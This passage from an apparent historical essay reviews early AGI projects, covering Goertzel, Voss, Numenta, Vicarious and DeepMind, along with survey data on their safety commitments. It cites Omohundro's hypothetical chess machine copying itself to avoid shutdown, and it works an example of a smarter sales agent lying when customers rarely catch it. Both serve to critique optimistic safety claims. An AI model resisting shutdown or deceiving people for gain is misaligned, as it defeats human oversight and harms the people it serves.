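Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, distinguishes three kinds of catastrophe: strong actors concentrating power, weak actors causing destructive chaos, and people losing control of the AI itself. SingularityNET's promise best addresses the first. A network that no president or chief executive can command protects against such leaders using it to concentrate power, provided that its governance works. Goertzel admits that large token holders can capture votes weighted by wealth. He wants to counter this by giving weight to reputation and limiting what any majority may do, but he calls the problem "live, unsolved".

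Spreading the technology may increase the danger from weak actors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person able to run a powerful copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using it for mass murder, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is about 10% with 1,000 such people and about 63% with 10,000. A single owner would be safer than 10,000 people unless its own chance of doing so were above 63%.

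The calculation assumes that one copy is enough to do the damage. Goertzel replies that it usually won't be, because the intelligence will belong to the whole network, with its shared knowledge and cooperating agents, and a copy cut off from the network will fall behind. He has also promised "cryptographic laterality", a technique to make copying even harder. But he concedes that a state might rebuild enough of the network to compete. He also considers the possibility that an AGI a tenth as intelligent as the network could design a bioweapon. In that case the network's lead wouldn't help much, but he argues that secrecy wouldn't reliably prevent such a weapon either, because spies and reverse engineers would get hold of a company's AGI.

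Decentralised ownership does very little by itself about the third danger, an AI whose own goals are wrong. If 10,000 machines jointly run a mind with a harmful goal, dividing their ownership doesn't change the goal, and it could make shutdown much harder. Omohundro's chess machine had a reason to copy itself elsewhere so that nobody could switch it off, and a decentralised AGI would start out spread around the world.

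Goertzel has two replies. First, he says people could see the trouble coming because Hyperon's reasoning is readable. That would be valuable, but someone would still have to act on the warning. Second, he doesn't rely on decentralisation alone. He would make compassion "one of the top level goals" and then raise the AGI somewhat like a child, by working with it on education, healthcare and science. This is sensible, but it means the hardest part of the problem must again be solved in the software, as in 2002.

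He also argues that the obvious alternative, a pause, can't work, though in 2010 he listed one among humanity's options. Anthropic has proposed preserving the option of a pause, with several labs checking that the others have stopped. Goertzel replies that this verification depends on AGI needing huge, visible data centres, and that Hyperon won't need them. In the world his design would create, he writes, "the chokepoint is gone", but his own project would help remove it. For now the chokepoint seems to be getting stronger. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) observes that AI systems are growing and moving into ever larger data centres.

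### Goertzel on the risk in 2025 and 2026

Goertzel still says that human extinction is possible. In his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, he agreed that nobody can be certain AGI won't cause it, and wrote that his approach wouldn't guarantee a good outcome because "nothing can do that". When Shapira asked him in 2026 for the probability of doom, he said he saw no rational way to estimate it and offered "π percent". He also said that, given the choice between speeding up and slowing down everyone's AI research, he would speed it up, because he expected his team to finish first either way.

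He has also lowered his standard for a safe AGI. In 2026 he wrote that it must avoid destroying or enslaving people, which he calls "acatastrophe", and should preferably enjoy helping them, but doesn't need to share human values in every respect. He said he was very attached to the human species and wanted it to continue, a warmer position than in his 2004 essay.

In 2001 he guessed that the takeoff to superhuman intelligence would take a few years, but he now expects a massive increase in ability within six to 12 months of human-level AGI, and perhaps sooner. He considers the time between human-level AGI and superintelligence the most dangerous, because people will be fighting to control systems only slightly smarter than themselves.

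He spent much of 2025 studying whether an AI's goals stay stable as it rewrites itself. He convinced himself that they can in a system well above human level, because it has the resources to simulate the effects of a change before making it. He couldn't prove the same for a system barely as intelligent as a person, which is the stage he expects to be most dangerous. Stable goals in a superintelligence would only help if the original goals had survived that earlier stage.

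Goertzel has gained some practical experience from OmegaCLAW, which sometimes misunderstands its user and does "the wrong dumb thing", and has sometimes broken itself by editing its own code. The team now has it try each change on a clone first, as Goertzel told Yudkowsky in 2001 a self-modifying AI would probably do. This test can catch a change that stops the program working, but a slight change in what the program treats as kind would be much harder to notice.

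When he spoke to Shapira, the team hadn't yet given OmegaCLAW its "beneficial motivational system", though he expected it to be in place by the end of the summer. He also said his projects hadn't yet reached the point of giving up capability for better alignment. More than two decades after the MaximizeFriendliness node, he was again planning to add friendly goals to a system that was already running without them.

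Goertzel's 2002 promise concerned the goals an AGI would have, and it could in principle have held for an AGI owned by one company. He later added the promise of decentralised control without giving up the first. This second promise concerns who can direct the AGI, so a network could keep it even if its AGI had terrible goals. Both promises remain untested, since neither SingularityNET nor its partners have built an AGI.

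By 2026 he was adding a third, legal safeguard. OpenBGI (Open Beneficial General Intelligence) is to have a for-profit company and a nonprofit, and to run partly on SingularityNET's infrastructure. He told Shapira that OpenAI should have been set up this way, and that he was still trying to write agreements that would stop the company from squashing the nonprofit once there was an AGI to fight over.

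## Adaptive A.I.: a founder's confidence and an informal group of advisers

Peter Voss has been trying to build AGI for about as long as Goertzel, but he has worried much less about how it would behave, because he believes greater intelligence brings better morals. His first AGI company, Adaptive A.I. Inc., made no known promise about its own conduct. In a 2005 talk, Voss mentioned a group of advisers, which was the nearest thing to a safeguard he described. By 2008 he was in the business of automating phone calls.

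### From an AGI engine to call centres

Before he took up AI, Voss built a 400-person software company in South Africa, took it public in 1987 and later sold it, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Peter Voss*. He told InTechnology, an Intel podcast, that he then spent five years studying intelligence. He also said that he, Goertzel and Legg coined the term AGI in 2002 while choosing a title for a book, though LessWrong Wiki credits Legg and Gubrud.

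Adaptive A.I., or a2i2, began in December 2001, according to *Justin Corwin*, Lifeboat Foundation's biography of one of the company's programmers. The company had little cash, and a year later, in *Seeking additional team members for AGI project*, Voss (2002) offered recruits mostly equity and "satisfaction". He wanted one or two people to design training and testing tasks for the system.

By April 2005, after more than three years on a proof of concept, a2i2 had moved to full-scale development. *Job* (Dienes 2005), an advertisement on SL4, sought a chief technical officer to hire and manage a much larger team of up to 20 to 30 engineers and scientists. It listed no safety duties. The company planned to sell products based on its AGI engine, but not to design the engine for any one of them.

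Voss's plan for a general engine became harder to pursue once he had customers. He launched Smart Action Company in 2008 to automate calls for businesses. He said in an undated interview with Faggella, *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22?*, that programming human knowledge into a system by hand always gets good results faster and more cheaply, so there are "tremendous commercial pressures to make your AI narrow". To separate the research from the business, he stopped running Smart Action in 2013 and started AGI Innovations, where he continued work on the engine using money from call handling.

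AGI Innovations produced a prototype personal assistant called Aigo, and Voss founded Aigo.ai in 2017. The company again does both AGI and commercial work, in separate divisions. The commercial division sells call centres what Voss calls "a chatbot with a brain". He told InTechnology that it had saved 1-800-Flowers and its sister companies from needing thousands of call-centre operators.

Smart Action continued without him. Two private equity firms, Staley Capital and TVC Capital, refinanced it in February 2018, according to socalTECH's *SmartAction Finds Funding From Staley, TVC Capital* (2018), which lists Royal Caribbean, Office Depot and MGM Resorts among the company's clients. FinSMEs' *SmartAction Secures New Funding* (2018) also lists a third backer, G-Bar Ventures, and two lenders. After another round in May 2023, SmartAction (2023) put its growth capital at $38 million. In July 2024,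 Capacity (2024), a customer-support software company in St. Louis, announced that it had bought the firm.

| Company | Product | Known funding | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive A.I., 2001 | A general-purpose AGI engine | Staff took equity in place of most of their pay; investors unknown | AGI Innovations took over the engine |
| Smart Action, 2008 | Automated call handling | $38 million in growth capital by 2023 | Capacity bought it in 2024 |
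| AGI Innovations, 2013 | The next version of the engine | Income from call handling | Voss is still listed as its head |
| Aigo.ai, 2017 | Call-centre chatbots and AGI research | Sales to companies such as 1-800-Flowers; investors unknown | Voss is chief executive |

The only investment figure available is for the one company in the table that wasn't trying to build AGI.

### What Voss expected in 2005

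On 10 December 2005 Voss spoke in Florida at a meeting on the law of "transhuman persons". The host, Terasem Movement, published the talk in its journal as *Implications of Adaptive Artificial General Intelligence, for Legal Rights and Obligations* (Voss, 2006). He warned readers that he was making controversial statements he didn't have room to support.

His own company's projection was that AGI would arrive in three to six years, and he expected things to move quickly after that:

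1. The machine reaches a "ready to learn" stage, at which it knows enough to go and study by itself.
2. It learns to program. Unlike a person, it has the blueprints of its own design, so it can become a seed AI.
3. A "firm take-off" follows, lasting "months rather than years". It can't happen overnight because hardware takes time to improve and systems take time to redesign.

Voss thought all this would happen long before people could do much to raise their own intelligence, because connecting an AI to a human brain was a much harder problem than building a standalone one. So people couldn't lessen the impact by upgrading themselves first, since they would need AGI to do it.

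He was just as doubtful about the law. He expected frightened governments to try to restrict AGI, perhaps keeping it for themselves, but to fail because too many people around the world already had the essential knowledge. He also thought lawmakers and courts would be far too slow for a takeoff lasting months.

Voss's point about speed is reasonable if he was right about the takeoff. His point about knowledge is weaker, because a government could still control the chips and data centres if AGI needs a lot of them. Like Goertzel, Voss doesn't think AGI will need that many. He told InTechnology that the systems Aigo was building would run on a five-year-old laptop, though he expected smarter ones to need more computing power.

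If the law was useless and nobody could reverse the development of AGI, a lot depended on what the first company to build one chose to do. Voss partly recognised this when he said there would be a big difference between a2i2 building the first AGI and the military building it. But he didn't say what a2i2 would do when its machine became ready to learn, such as whether it would pause, run tests or ask anyone's permission.

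Voss's view of the takeoff also makes his confidence harder to defend. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, a May 2003 message to SL4 and another AGI list, Schoon (2003) named Voss and Goertzel as opponents of a rule that Schoon attributed to Yudkowsky, that nobody should try to build a mind without a way to ensure that it could be trusted with its own values. Schoon thought the dispute might only be about when to work on Friendliness, and that the answer depended partly on whether a danger could arise too fast for people to correct it. Goertzel could at least say that he expected time to study early systems, but Voss expected months, so he needed the machine to be good almost from the start.

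### Who were the advisers?

Near the end of the talk, Voss asked how people should prepare for AGI. He said he was keen to "put something together", and that some people had already begun meeting to think about this. He added that a2i2 had "a core group of advisors who are trying to think ahead" and guide the technology in the best possible way.

He is not known to have said anything else about the advisers. He didn't name them or say how many there were, and it isn't clear whether the company's advisers were the same people as the group he had just mentioned. He also didn't say whether they could see the engine, object to a decision or stop the work. They could have been a board that met every month or a few friends he talked to occasionally.

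Yudkowsky specified when staff should call his proposed "Friendship Evangelist", even though the Evangelist couldn't have stopped a project either. To count as an outside check, a2i2's group would have needed a firmer arrangement, such as a right to inspect the work or an agreed point at which Voss had to consult them.

Only one public reference to the group has turned up, and what happened to the group afterward is unknown. Voss may have disbanded it, or he may have stopped talking about it because a2i2 wasn't close to AGI or because buyers of phone software had no reason to ask.

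Voss reasoned that the law would fail and the takeoff would be fast, which left the builders' judgement as one of the few remaining protections. Yet he devoted only about a sentence to the advisers who were supposed to improve it.

### Does more intelligence make a machine more moral?

Voss spent much more of the talk on the character of the AGI itself. He called his view of AGI's moral influence controversial, and admitted that he hadn't explored part of it "to a great degree". Put in order, the argument runs roughly like this:

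1. An AGI will think through the consequences of its own actions, and of ours, better than we do.
2. A lot of bad behaviour comes from not thinking things through. Everyone ultimately wants people to be happy, but short-term decisions, such as starting wars, often have the opposite result.
3. An AGI will lack the primitive survival instincts that often make people behave badly.
4. Many virtues, such as honesty and integrity, are "just a by-product of rationality".
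5. An AGI will therefore have many of the moral virtues, unless somebody designs it to be harmful.

Voss expected the benefit to spread to AGI's users. A personal AGI could ask someone about to lose their temper whether that was a smart thing to do. He thought people would rely on it more and more until they could no longer tell its decisions from their own, and that they would be better for it. When he described such assistants again at the Singularity Summit in September 2007, Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, wondered whether anyone could ignore suggestions from something so much smarter. If nobody could, the assistant's values would matter even more.

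The standard objection, which Muehlhauser raised with Goertzel in 2012, is that an agent's skill at reaching its goals doesn't determine what those goals are. Philosophers call this the orthogonality thesis. Very clever people, for example, have had widely different morals. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett call the idea that smarter AI will be more moral an "unspoken assumption" and cite the thesis against it.

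The objection weakens the second premise most. Thinking ahead improves the behaviour of someone who already wants other people to be happy. Voss says that all people do, but his claim about humans doesn't cover his machine. An AGI that wanted something else would use the same foresight to get it.

The fourth premise needs more care, because honesty often does pay. Take an automated sales agent, with invented numbers. An honest call earns $40. A misleading call earns $60, but if the customer finds out, the company loses $100 in future business. If p is the chance of being found out, then:

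expected value of misleading = 60 − 100p

Honesty is the better policy whenever p, the chance that customers catch the lie, is above 20%. At 30%, misleading the customer is worth only $30, so an agent that cares only about money will tell the truth. If the agent becomes much smarter and customers catch it only 5% of the time, misleading them is worth $55, and the same agent will lie. But if it also counts the harm to the customer as a $30 loss, the lie is worth only $25, and the agent will tell the truth again. In this example, intelligence affects how well the agent can deceive people, but whether it wants to depends on its goals.

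Real dealings are more complicated, and a reputation for honesty may be worth much more than $100. But the argument that honesty is a by-product of reason is strongest for rough equals who can catch each other lying, and weaker for a machine that is, as Voss predicted, substantially better than people at reasoning.

Voss had thought about ethics for years before the talk and had tried to devise a moral system based on rationality. *About Peter Voss*, an undated biography, describes him as largely sympathetic to Objectivism, Ayn Rand's philosophy, which bases ethics on rational self-interest. He called his own project "Optimal Living", meaning a life that is as long and as good as possible. If his virtues are rules for living well, someone who wants to live well has reason to follow them. Yet in the talk he said he didn't believe AGIs would genuinely want life, power or protection. He would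 need to explain why a machine that doesn't want these things would adopt virtues meant for living well.

The lack of survival instincts also has a drawback. Evolution presumably gave people their affection for children and friends as well as their aggression, so a machine without the bad instincts might also lack the good ones. Voss himself said that an AGI would be "extremely naïve" in some ways because it wouldn't go to kindergarten, play with friends or have its dog die. A machine could also protect itself without a survival instinct, as Omohundro's chess machine would in order to keep playing. At the 2007 summit, Omohundro proposed teaching AIs values such as love and compassion, which assumes that intelligence alone won't give them these values.

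### How Voss might answer

No direct reply by Voss to the orthogonality thesis is known, though the title of one of his later essays, *Improved Intelligence Yields Improved Morality*, shows that he held to his position. The 2005 talk contains a partial answer.

He thought that an AGI would have no agenda for its own life unless somebody designed one into it, and he saw little reason for anyone to do so, since people would want machines that did things for them. On this view, it is a mistake to worry about an AGI having strange goals. This is a reasonable response to films in which machines simply turn evil, but it does little to address Yudkowsky's example of the tiny mannequins, in which people gave the machine a nice-sounding goal and the way it pursued that goal caused the harm.

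Voss might say that only a stupid machine would make that mistake. Early in the talk he observed that an intelligent mind understands rules in context. Someone who learns never to hurt another person, for example, also works out that self-defence is an exception. So an AGI given a badly worded instruction could tell what its makers meant. That seems right, but it would also have to care what they meant, because a mind can understand what someone wants and still act against it, as a con artist does.

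Voss found an AGI without a mind of its own "much more frightening" than one with its own mind, because a tool is only as moral as the person using it, while an independent mind "may well be benign, rational, and moral". But he had also said that AGIs would have no agenda of their own and would do things for us, which sounds a lot like a tool. An AGI's good judgement protects people only if it refuses wicked orders. To refuse, it must have some values that override its user's, and somebody has to get those values right.

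He also presumed that a military AGI built to kill the enemy would have a different psychology from one built to help people in daily life. That is sensible, but it implies that the designers' purpose shapes an AGI's character. If intelligence were enough to make an AGI moral, the military's would become as moral as his.

### The same view for twenty years

| When | On timing | On safety |
|---|---|---|
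| December 2005 | Three to six years | Little evidence that AGI would harm people unless designed to; misuse by people is the bigger concern |
| September 2007 | Quite likely under five years, almost certainly under ten | AI assistants could help people to make good moral choices |
| April 2014 | Revised, to an unspecified date | More intelligence will be good for mankind |
| After ChatGPT's release | No date; language models won't get there | More intelligence makes AI safer; little concern about direct risk |
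| 2025 | Language models may not be the path | AGI could lead to human flourishing |

The 2014 entry comes from *Peter Voss on AI* (Danaylov, 2014), an interview that also covered friendly AI and *Our Final Invention*, a book about the dangers of AI. The last entry comes from *Principles of AGI with Peter Voss*, MPCR Lab's notice for a talk.

His forecasts were the testable part of his optimism, and they proved wrong. The 2005 projection reached its deadline at the end of 2011, and the 2007 forecast, which he had qualified with "almost certainly", reached its own in September 2017. In the interview with Faggella he was still mentioning 18 months and three years as possible time-frames for commercial uses of near-human AGI. The missed forecasts don't refute his claim about morality, since he had no AGI whose behavior could test it, but they are a reason to be careful with his confidence in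 general.

On InTechnology, Voss gave technical reasons for expecting language models to fall short of AGI, mainly that a model's core can't keep learning as it receives new information. If Nvidia's Jensen Huang was right in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, it was built using an approach Voss had ruled out.

His worries have changed more than his conclusion. In 2005 his main fear was AGI in the wrong human hands. On InTechnology he talked instead about the disruption "radical abundance" would bring, which he thought people would struggle to cope with, as some lottery winners do. He wanted everyone to own a personal assistant that "serves your agenda" and not a corporation's. That would spread the benefits widely, but it would also give AGI to the people he had feared would misuse it, and an assistant that serves its owner's agenda is close to the tool he once found so frightening. His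 old answer was that the assistant would make its owner a better person, which would now have to be true for every owner.

In the same interview he described a curriculum that teaches Aigo's system to think critically and avoid logical fallacies. He didn't describe any equivalent lessons in kindness, which is consistent with his theory that good reasoning should produce most of the virtues by itself.

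### What could call centres have tested?

Voss could automate phone calls and still believe that AGI will be moral, because that belief required nothing of the business. But the work made it so hard to follow his 2005 plan to keep the engine general that he moved the research into another company. A safety measure that made the product slower or more expensive would have come under the same pressure, but he isn't known to have had one.

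The business could also have produced some modest evidence about the fourth premise. A call-centre agent works for a company but talks to customers who may want something different, such as a refund. Smart Action could have given a weaker and a stronger version of its software the same commercial goal, then counted how often each misled callers when lying would help achieve it. If honesty is a by-product of rationality, the stronger version should have lied less. There is no sign that anyone tried this, and software that mostly followed a script wouldn't have been very good for testing the idea.

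On privacy, Voss made a useful claim that outsiders could check. He told InTechnology that Aigo stores each customer's profile separately, so that a client company can delete one person's history completely. For 1-800-Flowers, that meant separate profiles for 20 million people. But when the interviewer asked about pooling customers' data, he said that was up to each company, so the design does not guarantee that clients will treat their customers well.

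The advisers could also have advised Voss on questions such as which clients to accept or how to treat the operators whose jobs the software replaced, but there is no evidence that he asked them.

Smart Action had no known safety promise, so its sale to Capacity doesn't show whether a new owner would have kept one. Capacity's announcement covers voice agents and customer service, and doesn't mention AGI or safety. The terms are confidential and could include a safety clause, but one would be odd in the sale of a call-handling business that Voss had stopped running eleven years earlier.

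## How common safety commitments were among AGI projects

Goertzel and Voss may not be typical of the people who have tried to build AGI. The best evidence about the others comes from two surveys by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 active projects. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues, including Baum, found 72 across 37 countries.

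Neither survey covers the early 2000s. The closest thing to a poll from that decade is AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, which summarizes the expectations of 21 people at a 2009 AGI conference. Their median estimate gave AI a 50% chance of passing the Turing test by 2040. People who thought they had three decades left were under less pressure to make safety commitments than Voss, who expected AGI within a few years.

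### How the surveys worked

The 2020 team started with the 2017 list, projects they already knew and suggestions from readers. They also went through older reviews of the field, recent AGI journal issues and conference papers, and search results from Google, LinkedIn, Crunchbase (a database of companies) and GitHub (a site where programmers share code). Crunchbase and GitHub supplied 25 of the 39 projects new to the survey.

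They included groups working on deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, only if a group said explicitly that it was trying to build AGI, because there were too many to examine one by one. A project counted as active if it had shown any public activity in the previous three years, even a website update, so one that disbanded in 2019 still counted as active in 2020.

Using only public statements, the team then gave each project one of four codes for its engagement on safety:

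- Active, if it had dedicated efforts to address AGI safety.
- Moderate, if it acknowledged safety issues but had no dedicated efforts.
- Dismissive, if it argued that the concerns were wrong or misguided.
- Unspecified, if the team couldn't find enough to judge.

A project that worked on safety counted as active even if it rejected other people's fears. For example, Susaro, a small company led by Richard Loosemore, said its design made it "virtually impossible" for its systems to become unfriendly. Loosemore had also called a class of AGI doomsday scenarios "logically incoherent".

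| Group of projects | Total | Active on safety | Moderate | Dismissive | Unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running in 2017 and found that year | 45 | 13 | 4 | 2 | 26 |
| Running in 2017, including those found later | 70 | 16 | 11 | 4 | 39 |
| Running in 2020 | 72 | 18 | 12 | 4 | 38 |

In 2020, a quarter of the projects counted as active on safety, and slightly more than half had no position that the team could identify. Some of the projects with no identified position may have been doing safety work in private, but it is very hard for outsiders to hold a project to a commitment it hasn't made public.

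### Companies and universities

Baum found in 2017 that corporate projects were more likely than academic ones to say they wanted to benefit humanity and to be active on safety. The difference in goals was still clear in 2020, when 26 of the 45 projects based at least partly in companies stated humanitarian goals, while 12 of the 15 academic projects said they wanted to advance knowledge.

The difference between corporate and academic projects on safety looks much less reliable. Among projects based in only one type of institution, 19 of 42 corporate projects (45%) and 5 of 13 academic ones (38%) were active or moderate. One more active or moderate project among the 13 academic ones would have closed the gap. In the individual entries, only 9 of the 42 corporate projects (21%) were coded "active", compared with 4 of the 13 academic ones (31%), which reverses the order. All four dismissive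 projects were companies.

Fitzgerald and colleagues also warn that a project's public statements may not match its actions or goals. They write in the full report that some projects might pursue their own interests recklessly while "presenting a responsible, ethical front to the public".

Only three of the 45 corporate projects in the survey stated profit as a goal. One of them was Voss's AGI Innovations, listed as AGi3. Presumably many of the other 42 also hoped to make money. If companies leave such an ordinary motive out of their public statements, their statements about safety are probably selective too.

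### What earned a project its code

The entries for six projects show that a project could be coded on very little evidence. The last column distinguishes belief claims, design claims and conduct pledges.

| Project | Code in 2020 | Evidence in its entry | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCog | Active | Its wiki says an AGI should be able to behave much more ethically than any human | Belief claim |
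| SingularityNET | Unspecified | None | None |
| Vicarious | Active | Its website promises "high standards of industrial safety" and attention to safety issues as products develop | Loose conduct pledge |
| HTM (Numenta) | Dismissive | Its founder sees no threat to humanity | Belief claim |
| Cyc | Active | A partner's website says the software gives reasons for and against each conclusion | Design claim |
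| AGi3 (Voss) | Moderate | Voss said in a 2015 interview that AGI involves "risks and dangers" | Belief claim |

Goertzel led both OpenCog and SingularityNET, yet the survey rated OpenCog as active on safety and SingularityNET as unspecified. The survey team apparently didn't count SingularityNET's case for decentralised control as engagement with safety. They based OpenCog's rating on an optimistic belief, which isn't the dedicated effort that the survey's own definition of "active" requires. "Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness" would have been better evidence for that rating.

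Cyc is a store of common-sense knowledge that Doug Lenat began building in 1984. It is useful to be able to read its reasoning, and a customer could check whether that reasoning is in fact readable. But people who can read the reasoning still don't know what the company would do if that reasoning turned out to be dangerous.

GoodAI and Cognitive Science & Solutions were both coded "active". GoodAI, a Prague company, reported having a safety team with a named leader, while the entry for Cognitive Science & Solutions cites only a slogan calling its AI trustworthy, explainable, reliable and repeatable. Mauhn, a Belgian company that advertised a focus on "ethics and safety", was coded only "moderate".

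Against this background, Goertzel's writing of 2002 about Novamente's goals was unusual. Very few of the survey's entries contain anything as specific.

The codes also measure what projects said about safety better than they measure whether outsiders could inspect the projects' work. Numenta, coded as dismissive, published AGI code that outsiders could inspect, while AGi3, coded as moderate, did not.

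Companies don't automatically adopt the safety concerns of the people they hire, or at least don't always publish them. AIBrain, founded in Seoul in 1997, wanted to build "human-like AI". Its chief scientist was Steve Omohundro, who had argued that even a chess machine might resist shutdown. But the team found no safety statement from the company and noted that Omohundro had done his safety work elsewhere.

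### Did any project change its position?

Four projects' safety classifications changed between 2017 and 2020, all upward. Cyc and Leabra, an academic brain-modelling project, went from unspecified to active. NNAISENSE, a Swiss company, went from unspecified to moderate, and Vicarious from moderate to active. Fitzgerald and colleagues attribute two of these changes to the projects themselves and two to mistakes in the earlier survey. Leabra was misclassified in that survey because a paper on making brain-like AGI safer had been overlooked.

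No project moved down, but this is weak evidence that nobody dropped a commitment, because the survey accepted old statements as evidence of a current position. FLOWERS, a French robotics project, was rated active on safety because of a 2011 paper about robots interacting with people. That paper would still have counted in 2020 even if the project's researchers had lost interest in safety in 2012.

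The comparison also covers fewer projects than it seems to. Of the 70 projects now known to have been running in 2017, 57 were still running in 2020, but the first survey had examined only 33 of those. The team found the other 24 later, so nobody had recorded their positions at the time.

### Numenta, which promised nothing

Jeff Hawkins, who had earlier founded Palm Computing, started Numenta in 2005. He wanted to build intelligent machines by learning how the neocortex, the large outer part of the human brain, works. The company called its approach hierarchical temporal memory, or HTM. CB Insights, in an undated list of AGI startups, puts Numenta's total funding at $23.6 million, compared with $68 million for Vicarious.

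Numenta had humanitarian goals, but no safety promise from it has been found. This is consistent with Hawkins's belief that the technology posed little danger.

One of his reasons was that people confuse intelligence with self-replication. *Reverse engineering the neural cortex* (2014), a blog post that reproduces an EE Times report, says he told an audience that AI isn't inherently dangerous, but the ability to self-replicate is. The distinction makes sense, because a virus can spread around the world without any intelligence, while a clever machine that can't copy itself is at least confined to one place.

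His other main reason comes from his theory of the brain. In his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*, he treats intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world, and argues that such a model has no goals or emotions of its own. A machine that copied only the neocortex would therefore not want to take over anything.

Both reasons are weaker once somebody puts the machine to work. Software is easy to copy, and copying itself would serve the goal of Omohundro's chess machine even though nobody had built it to replicate. A model without goals may be harmless, but customers will want a machine that does something, so someone has to give it goals. According to the survey, Hawkins had applications in energy, medicine and space travel in mind. The safety of those machines would depend on the goals people gave them, which is the problem Yudkowsky and Goertzel had been arguing about since 2001.

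Hawkins also saw a danger in not building AGI. He wrote in 2017 that "the future success and even survival of humanity may depend on" truly intelligent machines. Someone who believes that will see a pledge to pause as risky.

Hawkins's view seems to have changed very little. In 2015 he wrote, "I don't see machine intelligence posing any threat to humanity." In July 2021, Harris questioned him about AI risk in the podcast episode *The Future of Intelligence*. According to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a blogger's account of the episode, Harris argued that machines would think so much faster than people that even their makers wouldn't understand what was happening inside them. Hawkins still saw no existential risk. In *Jeff Hawkins*, Faggella later spoke to him about an AGI that would preserve human knowledge and "live beyond us". This suggests that Hawkins was thinking about a future without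 humans, but not that he had come to fear that AGI would cause it.

In December 2014 he expected to "finish this off in less than five years", but Numenta was still a research project in 2020. His opinion about safety, like Voss's, is therefore untested.

New Sapience, a smaller American company, took nearly the opposite position, saying it had "thought deeply" about the risks and had chosen a "fully deterministic" approach because it was safer. Its founder, Bryant Cruse, dates the company to 2005 on one page and 2014 on another. A 2018 white paper from the company described its future machines as "reliable servants" that would receive their view of the world directly from their creators. This design claim is untested, and a deterministic program can still consistently do the wrong thing when given the same input.

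### The projects nobody counted

Any survey of running projects is open to survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that lasted long enough to be counted. This bias is visible in the two surveys.

Of the 45 projects that Baum listed in 2017, 12 (27%) were inactive by 2020. The 2020 team also found 25 projects that he had missed, of which only one (4%), BasicAI, was inactive by 2020. The difference is probably because an old project is much easier to find if it still exists, though the missed projects may have been unusually durable.

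As a rough estimate, if the projects that Baum missed disappeared at the same 27% rate as the ones he listed, the 24 survivors would be what was left of about 33 projects, and about nine would have disappeared. Fitzgerald and colleagues found one of those nine, so about eight would have left no trace that they could find after only three years. They treat their counts as lower bounds, but they thought that searching Crunchbase and GitHub in 2017 would have produced about the same total of 70, because profiles there tend to stay online after a project stops. This reasoning doesn't apply to projects that never had a profile.

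The gap grows quickly over longer periods. If 27% of projects had disappeared every three years, only about a fifth of those running in 2001 would have lasted until 2017. At 19%, the lower rate for all 70 projects, about a third would have lasted. Nobody knows the real rate for the 2000s, and the dot-com crash may have raised it. Webmind, for example, shut down 16 years before Baum published his survey.

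These losses could make safety promises look rarer or more common than they were. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 25 of 100 projects made a safety promise in 2001. If those 25 disappeared at the higher rate and the others at the lower one, projects that had made a promise would be only 16% of those left in 2017. With the rates swapped, they would be 37%. Both changes would result from which projects disappeared, regardless of whether any project kept its promise.

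Some of the projects that disappeared between the surveys cared about safety. AIDEUS, a Russian project, had published safety research. Real AI, a private company in Hong Kong, had worked on strategy for safe AGI and said its mission was to give humanity "a bright future" with it. In 2017, Microsoft bought and later absorbed Maluuba, a Montreal company that Fitzgerald and colleagues coded as moderate on safety. One Maluuba researcher had welcomed discussion of AI safety while warning against fear-mongering, but Fitzgerald's team found no safety work at the company for Microsoft to continue or drop.

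## Two firms sold to Google and Alphabet: Vicarious and DeepMind

Vicarious and DeepMind were both founded in 2010, at the end of the period. They are included because they were still aiming for AGI when they were sold, and their founders had talked publicly about its risks. DeepMind's founders had also asked their buyer to accept conditions. None of the earlier firms had a comparable sale. Webmind closed, and Smart Action had no AGI project or known safety promise when Capacity bought it.

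### Familiar people

Shane Legg connects DeepMind to the earlier companies. He worked for Goertzel at Webmind, and reportedly for Voss at Adaptive A.I., before starting DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman.

Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, according to the blog Millicosm's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's new history of DeepMind. Hassabis was looking for money. Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine 1843, that Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted one minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the conference. Thiel later provided £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. At the 2009 summit, he had said his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive.

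Dileep George co-founded Numenta with Jeff Hawkins and left in 2010 to start Vicarious with D. Scott Phoenix. Phoenix had been an entrepreneur in residence at Founders Fund, Thiel's venture capital firm, which became one of Vicarious's first investors.

### Vicarious and the asteroid comparison

In the World Economic Forum's *How artificial intelligence is getting even smarter* (2015), Phoenix said it was good that scientists were studying the possible dangers of AI, "just as it's good that we have scientists studying asteroids". But he thought the worry about AI was disproportionate, and he doubted that progress would be sudden enough to surprise the industry.

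The comparison overlooks that Vicarious, unlike astronomers studying asteroids, was trying to make the thing people were worried about, so it could decide how fast to go and what to check along the way. Phoenix's point about speed is better, since slow progress would give people time to notice problems. But he didn't say what Vicarious would do if progress were fast.

The founders publicly supported safety research. Phoenix signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter on AI in January 2015. George (2016) wrote that Vicarious had contributed to the letter and to a research document covering topics from the law on self-driving cars to verification algorithms. In the same article, he worried that media hype would distract people from the good that human-level AI could do. Freethink's *Meet the startup developing human-level artificial intelligence* similarly describes the team as mindful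 of the risks but far more impressed by the benefits.

Signing the letter committed Vicarious to very little, because a firm can support safety research without doing any. The firm's only known conduct pledge was the website line on "industrial safety" that Fitzgerald and colleagues cited in 2020, and that phrase could easily mean protecting workers from robot arms. That February, the Washington Post published George (2020), *Killer Robots?*, an opinion piece about the path to AGI whose headline ended "Let's Not Get Ahead of Ourselves".

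### What a flexible purpose corporation could do

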